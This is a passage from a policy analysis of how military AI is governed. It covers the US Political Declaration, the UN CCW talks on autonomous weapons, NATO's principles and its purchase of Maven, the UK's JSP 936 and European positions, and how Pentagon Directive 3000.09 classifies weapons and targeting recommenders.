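The Political Declaration covers recommenders and fusion software much more clearly, but it is not law. The United States developed it and unveiled it on 16 February 2023 at a summit on military AI in The Hague. States began endorsing it that November. Steene and Jenks reproduce the text with an informative commentary, but the commentary is not neutral, because Steene worked on the declaration and they wrote the piece partly to promote it.

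The declaration defines AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns or making recommendations. It uses "military AI capabilities" to cover weapons, decision support, payroll software, and systems that collect and fuse intelligence data, among others. It then lists ten measures, lettered A to J.

| Subject | What endorsing states should do | How far it goes |
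|---|---|---|
| Adoption (A) | Make sure their armed forces adopt the principles | Leaves the method to each state |
| Legal review (B) | Take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", to keep use lawful, and consider how AI could protect civilians | Training, or a system for reporting violations, can also be an appropriate step |
| Senior oversight (C) | Have senior officials oversee AI with high-consequence applications | Covers development and deployment, but not use |
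| Training and care (E, G) | Train those who use or approve a system to understand its limits and resist automation bias, and have relevant staff take appropriate care | Applies to commanders as well as operators |
| Auditable methods (D, F) | Make data sources, design procedures and documentation open to audit, and minimise unintended bias | Open to the state's own defence staff only |
| Testing (H, I) | Give each system a well-defined use, test it for that use throughout its life, and monitor systems that keep learning | More rigorous where failure would do more harm |
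| Deactivation (J) | Add safeguards against failure, such as a way to switch off a system that shows unintended behaviour | Applies to all military AI, including systems with no role in an attack |

Measure B does not settle the argument about recommenders, because a state could endorse the declaration, train its staff in the law of war and never review the software. Measure C arguably covers more than the US directive does. Steene and Jenks cite the Pentagon's senior reviews of autonomous weapons as an example of the oversight it describes, but the measure is expressly not limited to weapons. Helping to choose a thousand targets in a day is surely a high-consequence application, yet a stand-alone recommender falls outside the directive.

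The requirement for a well-defined use is probably the most helpful one to an auditor. A use such as "finding vehicles in daytime drone video for an analyst to check" is specific enough to test, while "supporting operations" is too vague. If the army later uses the same program to rank targets, the auditor can point out that the old tests do not cover the new task.

Endorsing states also say they will implement the measures, make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about what they have done. The declaration adds nothing to their obligations under international law. No inspector checks whether states follow it, and each state decides what information is appropriate, so outsiders may not be able to tell.

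### Who still supports it

Endorsements grew quickly at first. The United States announced 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023, and Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, reported 47 later that month. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) gives 54 for March 2024, when endorsing states met in the United States and planned three working groups. The latest available figure is 58, from the Congressional Research Service in late 2024.

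There is no public sign that the present US government has withdrawn its endorsement, but its recent decisions suggest little enthusiasm. In 2025 it voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI that mainly arranged informal discussions in Geneva. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records a vote of 167 to 5, with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also against.

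In February 2026 the United States also declined to sign the outcome of the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in A Coruña, Spain. It had unveiled the Political Declaration at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a commitment to 20 principles. These affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessment, robust testing and training. Countries would share information on national oversight only "where consistent with national security". Most of this resembles the Political Declaration, so the content alone does not easily explain the US refusal.

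More countries joined afterwards. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 by 26 February, compared with more than 60 for the outcome of the 2024 summit in Seoul. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had reached 45 by July. It includes Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Pakistan, Türkiye and Ukraine, but not the United States, China, Russia, India or Israel. The Sun Malaysia reported that several people at the summit said tensions between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign. If so, the low count may reflect those tensions more than countries' views on military AI.

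An American programme office can still use the declaration as a checklist, but it cannot count on anyone in Washington asking for the results.

### The UN talks and the November 2026 conference

A treaty on autonomous weapons would be binding, unlike either of these documents. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular weapons through separate protocols and has 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

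The expert group adopted its final report on the night of 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch, the report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that cannot comply. Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening it. The final version omits references to design, development and ethical considerations. The chair had already removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful weapons. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that he did so because some states objected to "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have watered down existing obligations.

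The chair explained that the report's description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system is *capable of* doing, whatever its designers intended, while the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons depends on what a weapon is intended to do. The Altius drone could attack alone but needs its operator's go-ahead in use, so it could be semi-autonomous for the Pentagon and autonomous in the UN text. The chair also said that people planning an attack have chosen the targets if they pick out a particular formation, but that the system is autonomous if they name a category, such as tanks, and it decides which objects in that category to attack.

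The ICRC supported the July draft as a basis for negotiations but wanted two additions. The first was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, in wording close to the mine ban treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC argued that such weapons would endanger wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. The second would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. An object that is military only because of how it is used, such as a bus carrying troops, may have returned to civilian use by the time of the strike.

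Russia opposed any new restrictions at a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia argued that existing law fully applies and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate and warned that more deliberation would not resolve the remaining disagreements. By then, 76 states supported negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention.

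Support was even wider at the General Assembly in October, where 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* lists the five states that voted against it as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, with China among nine abstentions. The United States had not opposed a December 2024 resolution that set up a meeting on the subject. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) names only Belarus, North Korea and Russia as voting against it.

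The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda because it objected to observers, including the EU, taking part in the debate. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules, but early on 21 November the parties agreed instead to two more years of work on "the elaboration of an international instrument". Notizie.it's *Armi autonome letali* (2026) reports that some countries had rejected the word "negotiation" and that the text does not mention a legally binding instrument.

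The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) says that the United States and Israel, as well as Russia, opposed binding commitments. Two EU diplomats quoted by Notizie.it also named Britain, South Korea, Japan and Türkiye, although none of those four had voted against the October resolution. A Brazilian diplomat complained that some countries were "hiding behind Russia". This is only what a few diplomats told reporters, but it would help explain how a call for negotiations won 163 votes in New York and then failed in Geneva a month later.

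Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered down", while Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) supports her view that it is possible, reporting that the experts can recommend the instrument's legal form, including a binding protocol. The experts are due to report to a meeting of the parties in 2028, where a single state could block the recommendation.

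## NATO principles and European national rules

NATO also decides by consensus, but in October 2021 its members agreed on six Principles of Responsible Use for AI in defence. Agreement was probably easier because the principles are short, general and not legally binding. They apply to all AI applications, so they cover the fusion software and targeting recommenders that the US directive mostly leaves out.

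### The six principles

NATO's first AI strategy describes each principle in a sentence or two but does not list the evidence that would satisfy it. A programme office has to work that out itself, and the right-hand column below gives one practical reading.

| Principle | What NATO and its members committed to | What a programme could show |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | AI that complies with national and international law, including the law of war and human rights law where they apply | A legal review where the law requires one, and legal advice on the intended use |
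| Responsibility and accountability | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", and clear human responsibility | A named person for each decision, from accepting the test results to approving a target |
| Explainability and traceability | AI that is "appropriately understandable and transparent", with methods for reviewing it | Records of data sources, model versions and outputs, and evidence that users understand what they see |
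| Reliability | Explicit, well-defined uses, and testing for those uses throughout the system's life | Test results for each use, repeated after significant changes |
| Governability | Suitable interaction between people and machines, and the ability to detect unintended consequences and disengage or switch off | A tested way to stop the system and to carry on without it |
| Bias mitigation | Proactive steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and data | Error rates for different groups of people, places and conditions |

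NATO's phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care" resembles the US directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the US phrase concerns the use of force, while NATO's covers any AI application, including software that schedules lorry repairs. Neither requires a person to approve each attack. NATO also requires clear human responsibility, which is much easier to document than judgment. An officer who approves forty proposed targets in an hour is clearly responsible for all forty but may have exercised judgment on hardly any of them, so a programme that only lists who is responsible has not shown that they exercised judgment.

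For a munition, governability mostly means being able to call off an attack. Software that recommends targets is easy to switch off, but a headquarters that has relied on it for two years may no longer be able to pick targets without it. A programme could test for this by making the software fail halfway through an exercise.

On bias, the strategy mentions individual traits such as gender and ethnicity. A targeting model that had learned to associate groups of young men with fighters would have this kind of bias, and the consequences would be far worse than those of bias in recruitment software.

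NATO revised the strategy in July 2024, partly because of generative AI, and kept the six principles. In the revision, NATO promised assessment templates, review processes and parts of an alliance-wide system for testing AI. It also said it was vital for the alliance to use the new technologies as soon as possible, where applicable.

The digital strategy that NATO (2026) published in January expresses weaker support for the principles. In 2021 the allies had committed to AI "in accordance with" them, whereas the new strategy calls for promoting and accelerating AI in NATO's digital services "with consideration for" them. One phrase in a document that 32 governments had to agree on is weak evidence, but the strategy's examples of how NATO will measure progress also suggest weaker support. They include gains in operational effectiveness from AI and the number of people who complete training,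 but not adherence to the principles.

### The review board and its certification standard

NATO created a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help put the principles into practice. Each member state nominates one person, who can come from government, a university, a company or civil society. The board writes toolkits for responsible AI, guides NATO's own bodies in applying the principles, and gives the allies a forum to share their experience.

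The board's most important planned product was a certification standard to help companies and institutions check that new AI and data projects follow international law and NATO's values. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) reports that the board began work on it on 7 February 2023 and planned to finish by the end of that year. Eighteen months later, the revised AI strategy still described best practice in testing and certification as something NATO had to develop. By late 2026 there was no public sign that the board had issued the standard. It may be circulating inside NATO, but a supplier that advertises a "NATO-certified responsible AI" product should have to identify the certificate.

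Even a finished standard would have limits, because the board planned a process standard. It would cover how a team works, for instance whether it documents its data and looks for bias, but would not set a minimum accuracy for the product. Two teams could follow it fully, and one could still build a much worse vehicle detector.

NATO's own bodies must comply with the standard once the board issues it. Until then, the people who run their AI projects periodically assess their own adherence to the principles. Self-assessment takes little effort and makes somebody think about each principle, but it is weak evidence because a project owner has a strong incentive to find the project satisfactory. The board's founding document adds to the pressure by directing the board not to "raise unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance". An auditor should treat a self-assessment as a list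 of claims and ask for the test results behind them.

### What "subject to NATO principles" means

NATO's principles for new weapons are a political commitment that each ally's defence ministry carries out itself. The board's toolkits are voluntary. NATO cannot fine a member or stop it from fielding a weapon, and no court hears complaints. The 2021 strategy calls the principles a "baseline" and says they do not replace any national or international obligation. An ally can therefore apply its own principles through its own procedure, and two allies can reasonably reach different conclusions about the same product.

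The NATO principles bind a company only if a contract requires it to follow them, and a general reference to "NATO principles" in that contract is unlikely to make the company supply error rates or a working off switch.

NATO has more power over systems it buys for itself than over those its members buy. As a customer, it can specify requirements, reject a product and keep it off NATO networks. It has also committed to conducting "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before it deploys AI, which goes beyond what it asks of its members.

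NATO also has some influence over the allies' own systems through its shared networks. The January 2026 strategy is advisory for member states but becomes mandatory when they join the networks that NATO sets up for consultation and NATO-led operations. The aim is for national systems to work together, so an ally may well have to adopt NATO's data formats before it connects a fusion system. NATO seems very unlikely to reject the same system because it had little testing for bias.

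At NATO, a designated authority must accredit a system as secure before anyone may deploy it on the alliance's classified networks. Mykolas Romeris University (2026) contrasts this accreditation with the conformity assessments under the AI Act and similar EU laws. A company that sells fusion software to a border agency and a NATO headquarters may need both accreditation and a conformity assessment. Accreditation is demanding, but it concerns whether an enemy could get into the system and its data, so an accredited recommender could still mistake tractors for tanks.

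### NATO's purchase of Maven

Maven is a good test of the principles because NATO bought it for itself and uses it for both intelligence fusion and targeting. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys and runs much of the alliance's technology, completed the purchase from Palantir on 25 March 2025, according to its *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). It bought the system for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations from SHAPE, its headquarters in Mons, Belgium. The agency took six months from outlining the requirement to acquiring the system, and described this as one of the fastest procurements in NATO's history.

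The purchase was quick partly because Palantir had no competitors. Rozouvan, in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, reports that the allies agreed to buy from a single source and that the system was already in use across nine NATO nations. That experience is relevant, but it came from other users with their own data and procedures, so it could not show how well Maven would work with the data and staff of a multinational headquarters.

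Several checks followed the purchase. NCIA's *Annual Report 2025* records that Maven passed user acceptance testing with SHAPE's operators in July 2025 and reached interim operational capability in December. The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) dates full technical capability to 22 June 2026 and reports the agency's finding that the system met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements. Separately, NATO's Security Accreditation Board cleared it to run on the classified network. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who runs the project, said this gave NATO "full authorization" to use Maven for exercises and missions.

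These checks cover part of the reliability principle. User acceptance testing normally establishes whether a system does what its users asked for, and accreditation deals with security. But the announcements of these milestones mention neither a self-assessment against the six principles nor the risk or impact assessment that NATO promised in 2021. The annual report says only, in general terms, that the agency "advanced compliance" with the principles, and does not connect this to Maven. NATO may well have carried out both assessments and classified them, but it could still confirm that they exist and give their dates without revealing anything useful to an enemy.

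In April 2025 the agency expected Allied Command Operations to start using Maven within 30 days, roughly two months before the operators finished testing it. Maven was used in an exercise that year, which is an acceptable way to try out unfinished software. An auditor would want to know whether anyone also used it for real operations before the assessments were complete.

Maven has also changed since the operators tested it. In SIGNAL Media's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*, David says that military staff had built just under 50 of their own applications on the platform by about mid-2026, and he expected "hundreds of builders" by the end of the year. NATO was also about to announce ten prototypes from outside developers, chosen from 425 submissions. David wants to use the platform to connect sensors and weapons across many countries. A test in July 2025 cannot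 have covered an application written a year later. This hardly matters for an application that fills in briefing slides, but one that filters or ranks targets needs its own tests, and NATO needs to know that it exists.

The number of users has also grown. According to its annual report, the agency planned for more than 1,000, while David later put the figure above 10,000 in SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reported on 30 November 2026 that Maven was open to everyone in Allied Command Operations and that NATO expected to extend it to the rest of its organisation. Some of the new users will presumably never work on targeting. Those who do need training in when to distrust the software's output, and training ten times as many people is a larger task than NATO planned for.

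One feature of Maven builds a principle into the software. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, who leads the project's AI work, told SIGNAL Media that a country can supply an image on condition that NATO does not use it for targeting. Maven can attach that condition to the image and keep it out of the targeting tools. This is clearly better than relying on a tired analyst to remember the restriction. But it depends on someone labelling the image correctly, and an analyst who saw the image elsewhere in the system may still remember what was in it.

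Lubecke said that machines have to communicate directly with each other and that "the human can only get involved when they have to", while keeping enough agency to change the course of a fight that is going badly. He was talking about how fast data has to move between systems on land, not about targeting policy. Still, a commander who steps in only when things go wrong is supervising, and NATO's principles do not settle whether such supervision is an appropriate level of judgment for an attack.

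Many Europeans worry more about who controls Maven. David says that NATO owns the data and controls every update. According to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, told Reuters that neither the company nor the US government can switch the system off remotely. Control over updates matters for testing as well as sovereignty, because NATO can only retest a new version before release if it decides the release date.

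NATO has few weapons of its own, so a member state's forces, acting under their own country's rules, would ordinarily carry out any strike planned with Maven.

### The United Kingdom's JSP 936

The EU AI Act leaves member states free to regulate military AI but doesn't require them to. The United Kingdom is a useful comparison because it is outside the EU and has a written procedure. In November 2024, its Ministry of Defence issued version 1.1 of *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, usually called JSP 936. A Joint Service Publication (JSP) is an internal ministry rulebook. Its first part contains rules that staff must follow, and its second contains guidance. Like the US directive, JSP 936 binds the department but not the public, and it applies to suppliers only through their contracts.

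JSP 936 requires the ministry to develop and use AI lawfully and in line with five principles, which AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* lists as human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The principles come from a 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible*. Most of them closely match NATO's, though lawfulness is not among the five because the ministry treats it as a separate requirement. The main addition is human centricity, under which project teams should assess a system's good and bad effects on people throughout its life. For a recommender, that should include effects on people who live near the targets as well as on the soldiers who use it.

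The British procedure, unlike the American one, applies whether or not a weapon is autonomous. The British government has declined to adopt an official definition of an autonomous weapon, although a House of Lords committee urged it to in 2023. JSP 936 applies to AI in general, so it covers a recommender even if no weapon is attached to it. However, a weapon that picks its own targets with old-fashioned software, as the Harpy does, might not count as AI. Only the legal weapons review and the ministry's ordinary safety rules would then apply to it.

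The UK Defence Journal reports that every major organisation in the UK Ministry of Defence has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance with the ethical principles. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) is these officers' first report on their work. An officer inside the organisation can spot problems early and knows which projects exist, which outsiders often don't, but may find it awkward to obstruct a project that the organisation badly wants. In the American senior review, the three officials who approve a weapon are less invested in the programme but see it only at two points.

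Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the British assessments are, because the second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page accompanying a discussion tool made with the ministry's research laboratory. Companies that work with the ministry can ask their contact there for access. A bidder would be wise to do so before naming a price, and to ask which official will have to accept the risk and what documents that official will expect.

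In 2026 the ministry's Defence AI Centre published an *AI Practitioner's Handbook* to help projects meet JSP 936. Burges Salmon, a law firm, regards it as an important indication of how the ministry expects suppliers to design AI and support their claims with evidence. The handbook covers a system's whole life because risks and obligations change, so a supplier that delivers a safety file with the product and never updates it has probably misunderstood what the ministry wants.

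### France, Germany and the Netherlands

All three countries are in both NATO and the EU, have endorsed NATO's principles and must review the legality of weapons under Article 36. Their best-known public positions on autonomous weapons are diplomatic and political statements, which are much less detailed than JSP 936.

In 2019 Florence Parly, then France's defence minister, said that France would not leave life-and-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine. In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee, an advisory body, rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted, under conditions, lethal weapons with some autonomous functions. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons completely outside human control. In 2022 France, Germany, the Netherlands and four other European states proposed to the UN expert group that states outlaw weapons that operate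 entirely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other lethal weapons with autonomous functions.

This may rule out very little, although it sounds stricter than the American position. Hardly any army wants a weapon outside its own chain of command. A person decides where to send even the Harpy, so France and Germany could put it in the permitted group without contradicting themselves. Whether such a weapon is acceptable then depends on the conditions attached to permission, which the statements describe only in general terms.

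The Netherlands prefers the term "meaningful human control" and is more explicit about where that control can take place. Its government has accepted the view of two advisory bodies that people can exercise it in the "wider loop", which includes choosing the weapon, setting target criteria and estimating civilian harm before launch. On this view, a person does not necessarily have to approve the final shot. The Dutch standard is therefore closer to the American "appropriate levels of human judgment" than its name suggests. Campaigners who call for "meaningful human control" often mean something stricter.

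None of these French, German or Dutch statements describes an equivalent of the US senior review, in which named top officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The three ministries could easily have such a step in their internal procurement rules, but citizens, suppliers and allies cannot tell from the statements who would have to approve a weapon.

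The three countries have been more outspoken about whose software they want. TVN24 reports that neither France nor Germany has adopted Maven for its own forces. In April the head of Germany's military cyber command ruled out buying it and called it unthinkable for a private company's employees to access a national military database. The French army has tested its own AI command system, Arcadia, in a NATO exercise, and the Dutch House of Representatives has called for an alternative to Palantir within two years, according to SIGNAL Media. Concerns about depending on a foreign supplier are reasonable, but they have little to do with human judgment. A European recommender could mislead an officer as easily as an American one, and each ministry would still have to decide what evidence to demand before using it.

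## Classifying a system under the US directive

Unlike the French, German and Dutch ministries, the Pentagon has published its rule for which weapons need senior approval, in Directive 3000.09. Few weapons seem to reach the senior review the directive requires. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that the directive had not yet required any weapon to go through this review. How a programme office classifies its weapon therefore usually determines whether senior officials review it.

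### The questions in order

The directive has included a flow chart since 2023, and experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision turned an amorphous process into a clear procedure. But the chart starts from a weapon system that the directive already covers, so a programme office has to check that first. The full set of questions is:

1. Is it a weapon system? The directive borrows its definition from the Department of Defense's dictionary of military terms, which requires one or more weapons, plus the related equipment, personnel and services they need for self-sufficiency.
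2. Does the directive exclude it anyway? The exclusions are cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually (by laser or wire, for example), mines and unexploded ordnance.
3. Once activated, can it select and engage targets without further input from an operator? If so, it is autonomous, even if somebody can stop it.
4. If an operator normally selects the targets, does the weapon also have a mode in which the Pentagon intends it to select them itself? One such mode is enough to take it out of the semi-autonomous exemption.
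5. Does one of the four exemptions in paragraph 1.2.d cover the intended use?
6. Does an earlier senior approval cover it? An approval stops covering a new version if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved.

An autonomous weapon with neither an exemption nor an earlier approval needs senior review. The Congressional Research Service points out that US policy does not prohibit these weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

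A system's classification under the directive does not depend on whether it uses AI. When the Pentagon released the 2023 text, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz said that autonomous weapon systems "are certainly not synonymous with artificial intelligence", according to Breaking Defense.

Some of the exclusions are broad. The directive does not cover a program that chooses and attacks enemy computer networks by itself, whatever damage it does. It also excludes a drone that flies itself and carries only a camera, but would cover the same drone if it were armed.

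### Why a type of tank is not a "specific target group"

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends heavily on the term "specific target group". An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can select several targets at once, but they have to form a discrete group. The Department of Defense's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. A general class of targets doesn't qualify, and neither does a specific type, such as one model of tank.

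This is because selecting a target means identifying it. An officer who picks out a column of tanks on a road has identified those tanks and can consider who else is on the road. If the officer instead programs a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model, the weapon identifies the target later, when it classifies an object detected by its sensor as that model. That object could be a captured tank that friendly troops are now driving.

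Missiles that lock onto a target only after launch are an awkward case, but the directive treats them as semi-autonomous if crews rely on tactics and procedures to make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. A missile that cannot tell one ship from another could meet this condition when fired at a flotilla in open sea, but probably not when fired into a busy strait.

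### The four exemptions

The exemptions depend on how the Pentagon intends to use the weapon:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons that apply lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic force, as long as they have no mode in which the Pentagon intends them to function as autonomous weapons.
2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that select and engage materiel targets for local defence, to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks. They must defend either fixed installations with personnel or platforms, such as ships, with personnel on board. The defence can be networked, so the weapon does not have to be located at the installation it protects.
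3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that select and engage materiel targets to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels on operational deployment.
4. Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets, in accordance with the Pentagon's separate directive on non-lethal weapons.

Materiel means equipment, as opposed to people. Kinetic force is physical, such as a bullet or a blast, and some forms of jamming are the usual example of non-kinetic force. The directive does not define time-critical or saturation attacks, but a time-critical attack presumably leaves too little time for a person to pick each target, and a saturation attack involves more targets than people can handle.

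The defensive exemptions do not cover weapons that attack people. The Department of Defense's 2012 wording allowed supervised weapons to defend crewed bases and platforms but not to select humans as targets. Neither wording makes it entirely clear whether the exemptions cover an attack on a crewed boat. They could well apply because the weapon is aiming at the boat, which is equipment, even though the crew would die. A programme office in this position can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, a body of officials from across the department, whether its weapon needs review.

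The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, which was not in the 2012 list, is looser than the one for crewed ships because it requires neither local defence nor a time-critical or saturation attack. Read literally, the directive gives the Pentagon more freedom to protect a drone boat with an autonomous gun than to protect a destroyer with one. This may be careless drafting, since it is hard to think of a good reason for the difference.

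The 2023 text also dropped a safeguard from the old directive, which required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not choose new targets if it lost communications. This probably matters less than it seems, because a drone designed to choose its own targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode and so would not qualify for the semi-autonomous exemption anyway.

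All four exemptions apply only to senior review. An exempt weapon must still go through the directive's testing, and its design must allow appropriate levels of human judgment.

### Documenting an exemption

A programme office cannot assume that its weapon is exempt. The directive tells the under secretary responsible for acquisition to make sure that the Pentagon's procurement guidance requires a written determination, before formal development and again before fielding, that the weapon's intended use falls within one of the exemptions. This requirement should apply whichever procurement route the programme takes.

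For a major programme, formal development starts at Milestone B, a decision point in the Pentagon's procurement process. For others, it starts after the preliminary design review. Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use, so sending a prototype to a unit in combat counts, but using it in an exercise does not. The second determination is useful because a weapon can acquire a new mode or mission during several years of development.

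The directive does not specify what the document should contain. For a ship's defensive gun, a convincing document would show separately that an operator can intervene in time, that the targets are materiel, that the gun is used only for local defence, that the ship has people on board, and that the attacks are time-critical or saturation attacks. The directive also does not require anyone outside the programme to check the determination, and the working group gives advice only when a military service or agency asks for it.

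The classification still matters after a weapon is fielded. Combatant commanders, who run American operations around the world, must ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions without specific approval. If a commander moved the ship's gun to a hillside and set it to fire at passing trucks, the original classification would not cover the new use.

### Six systems

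| System | Classification | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Homing missile that an operator locks onto a ship | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Crewed ship's close-in gun, firing at incoming missiles | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, if it meets the conditions for defending a crewed platform |
| Loitering munition that searches for a type of tank | Autonomous | Yes |
| Targeting recommender whose operator selects each target | Outside the directive, or semi-autonomous as part of a weapon | No |
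| The same recommender, wired to launch without approval | Autonomous | Yes, unless a defensive exemption applies |
| Fusion system with no weapon attached | Outside the directive | No |

The homing missile is the simplest of these. It may steer itself for the whole flight, but the operator chose the target ship. If the operator had to keep a laser on the ship until impact, the missile would probably count as manually guided, so the directive would not apply.

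The ship's gun can select targets, since it chooses which incoming missile to shoot at. It is exempt from senior review because of what it defends and what it shoots at, and because its operators can stop it. If they couldn't, the gun would need senior review.

Adding an officer who watches the loitering munition's video feed and can call off the attack makes it operator-supervised, but it still needs senior review because hunting tanks is not local defence. To make it semi-autonomous, the programme office would have to require an operator to select each tank, and remove or prohibit any mode that bypasses that step. Restrictions on its use could be enough, as they may be for the Altius drone, but they have to stay in force during a war, when jamming may give soldiers a strong reason to remove them.

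The recommender is not a weapon system if it is separate software that sends a list to a headquarters, but it is part of a semi-autonomous weapon if it comes with a missile battery. Neither version goes to senior review. However, only the version in the battery has to meet the directive's requirements for realistic testing and understandable displays, even if the code is identical.

The classification also depends on what the operator approves. An operator who approves each vehicle on a list of forty has selected forty targets. If the operator instead approves "all armoured vehicles the system finds in this valley tonight", the software selects the targets. If it can also order the shots, the recommender becomes part of an autonomous weapon.

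Connecting the recommender to the launcher clearly changes the classification, because the combined system contains a weapon and can select and engage targets by itself. The directive expressly requires review when a modification makes an existing weapon autonomous, so the system needs review even though both parts were already in service. Giving an officer ten seconds to veto each launch would not change the classification, because the officer would be supervising the system rather than selecting the targets.

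The fusion system is harder to classify because the armed forces call so many things weapons. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Distributed Common Ground System* (2025) describes a global network for analysing intelligence data as the "AN/GSQ-272 SENTINEL weapon system", but does not mention anything that fires on a target. This label cannot bring the network under the directive, because the dictionary definition of a weapon system requires at least one weapon. Even if it did, software that only analyses data does not engage targets and would not need senior review.

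### What the classification misses

A munition that picks one tank needs two rounds of approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials, while software that proposes a thousand targets in a day needs no such approval. The directive's duty to record an exemption covers only weapon systems, so a team that decides its recommender is not part of one does not have to write down why, and there is no document to check.

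*AI Decision Support Systems*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), attributes this to a flawed presumption that recommenders preserve human judgment because they inform the use of force without carrying it out. People who are short of time can hardly verify the recommendations independently. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised a related worry in June, when he asked the defense secretary how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations as well as by weapons.

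The gap is partly deliberate. Senior review is for weapons that act without further human decisions, whereas a person still has to decide whether to act on a recommendation. The missile that carries out the strike also has its own tests and legal review. But those tests would not reveal that the recommender confuses ambulances with armoured vehicles, because a missile that hit the ambulance it was aimed at would have worked as designed.

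Being classed as a weapon has other consequences. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, under a September 2026 memo from the defense secretary on counter-drone equipment, systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive legal review. The classification could also matter to AI companies. In a dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any such model in a fully autonomous weapon. Both statements concern only fully autonomous weapons, so they would remain true if such a model were choosing what to put at the top of a target list.

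Some insiders think that Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software, is already a weapon system. The Ukrainian news site Hvylya, in an account of the journalist Katrina Manson's reporting, says that Donahue, a four-star general, called it "absolutely a weapons system". Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer who once had the authority to launch Tomahawk cruise missiles, agreed. Other targeting experts disagreed but conceded to Manson that Maven "has unofficially been used for targeting".

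The dictionary does not clearly support either side. Maven could be "related equipment" for a launcher that receives its orders through it. But the launcher can fire without Maven, so it arguably does not need Maven for self-sufficiency. Probasco's practical point about training is stronger than the argument over the label. Operators of older automated weapons spent weeks learning how those weapons fail, and she thinks soldiers who make lethal decisions through Maven should have the same kind of training. The Pentagon could require this training now without changing any definitions.

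### Should the directive cover kill-chain software?

The White House order to update the directive prompted two proposals in July 2026. The more ambitious, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, would treat the software that runs the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system in its own right. It would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, in a munition or in the software that commands one, that can select and engage targets after activation without further human intervention.

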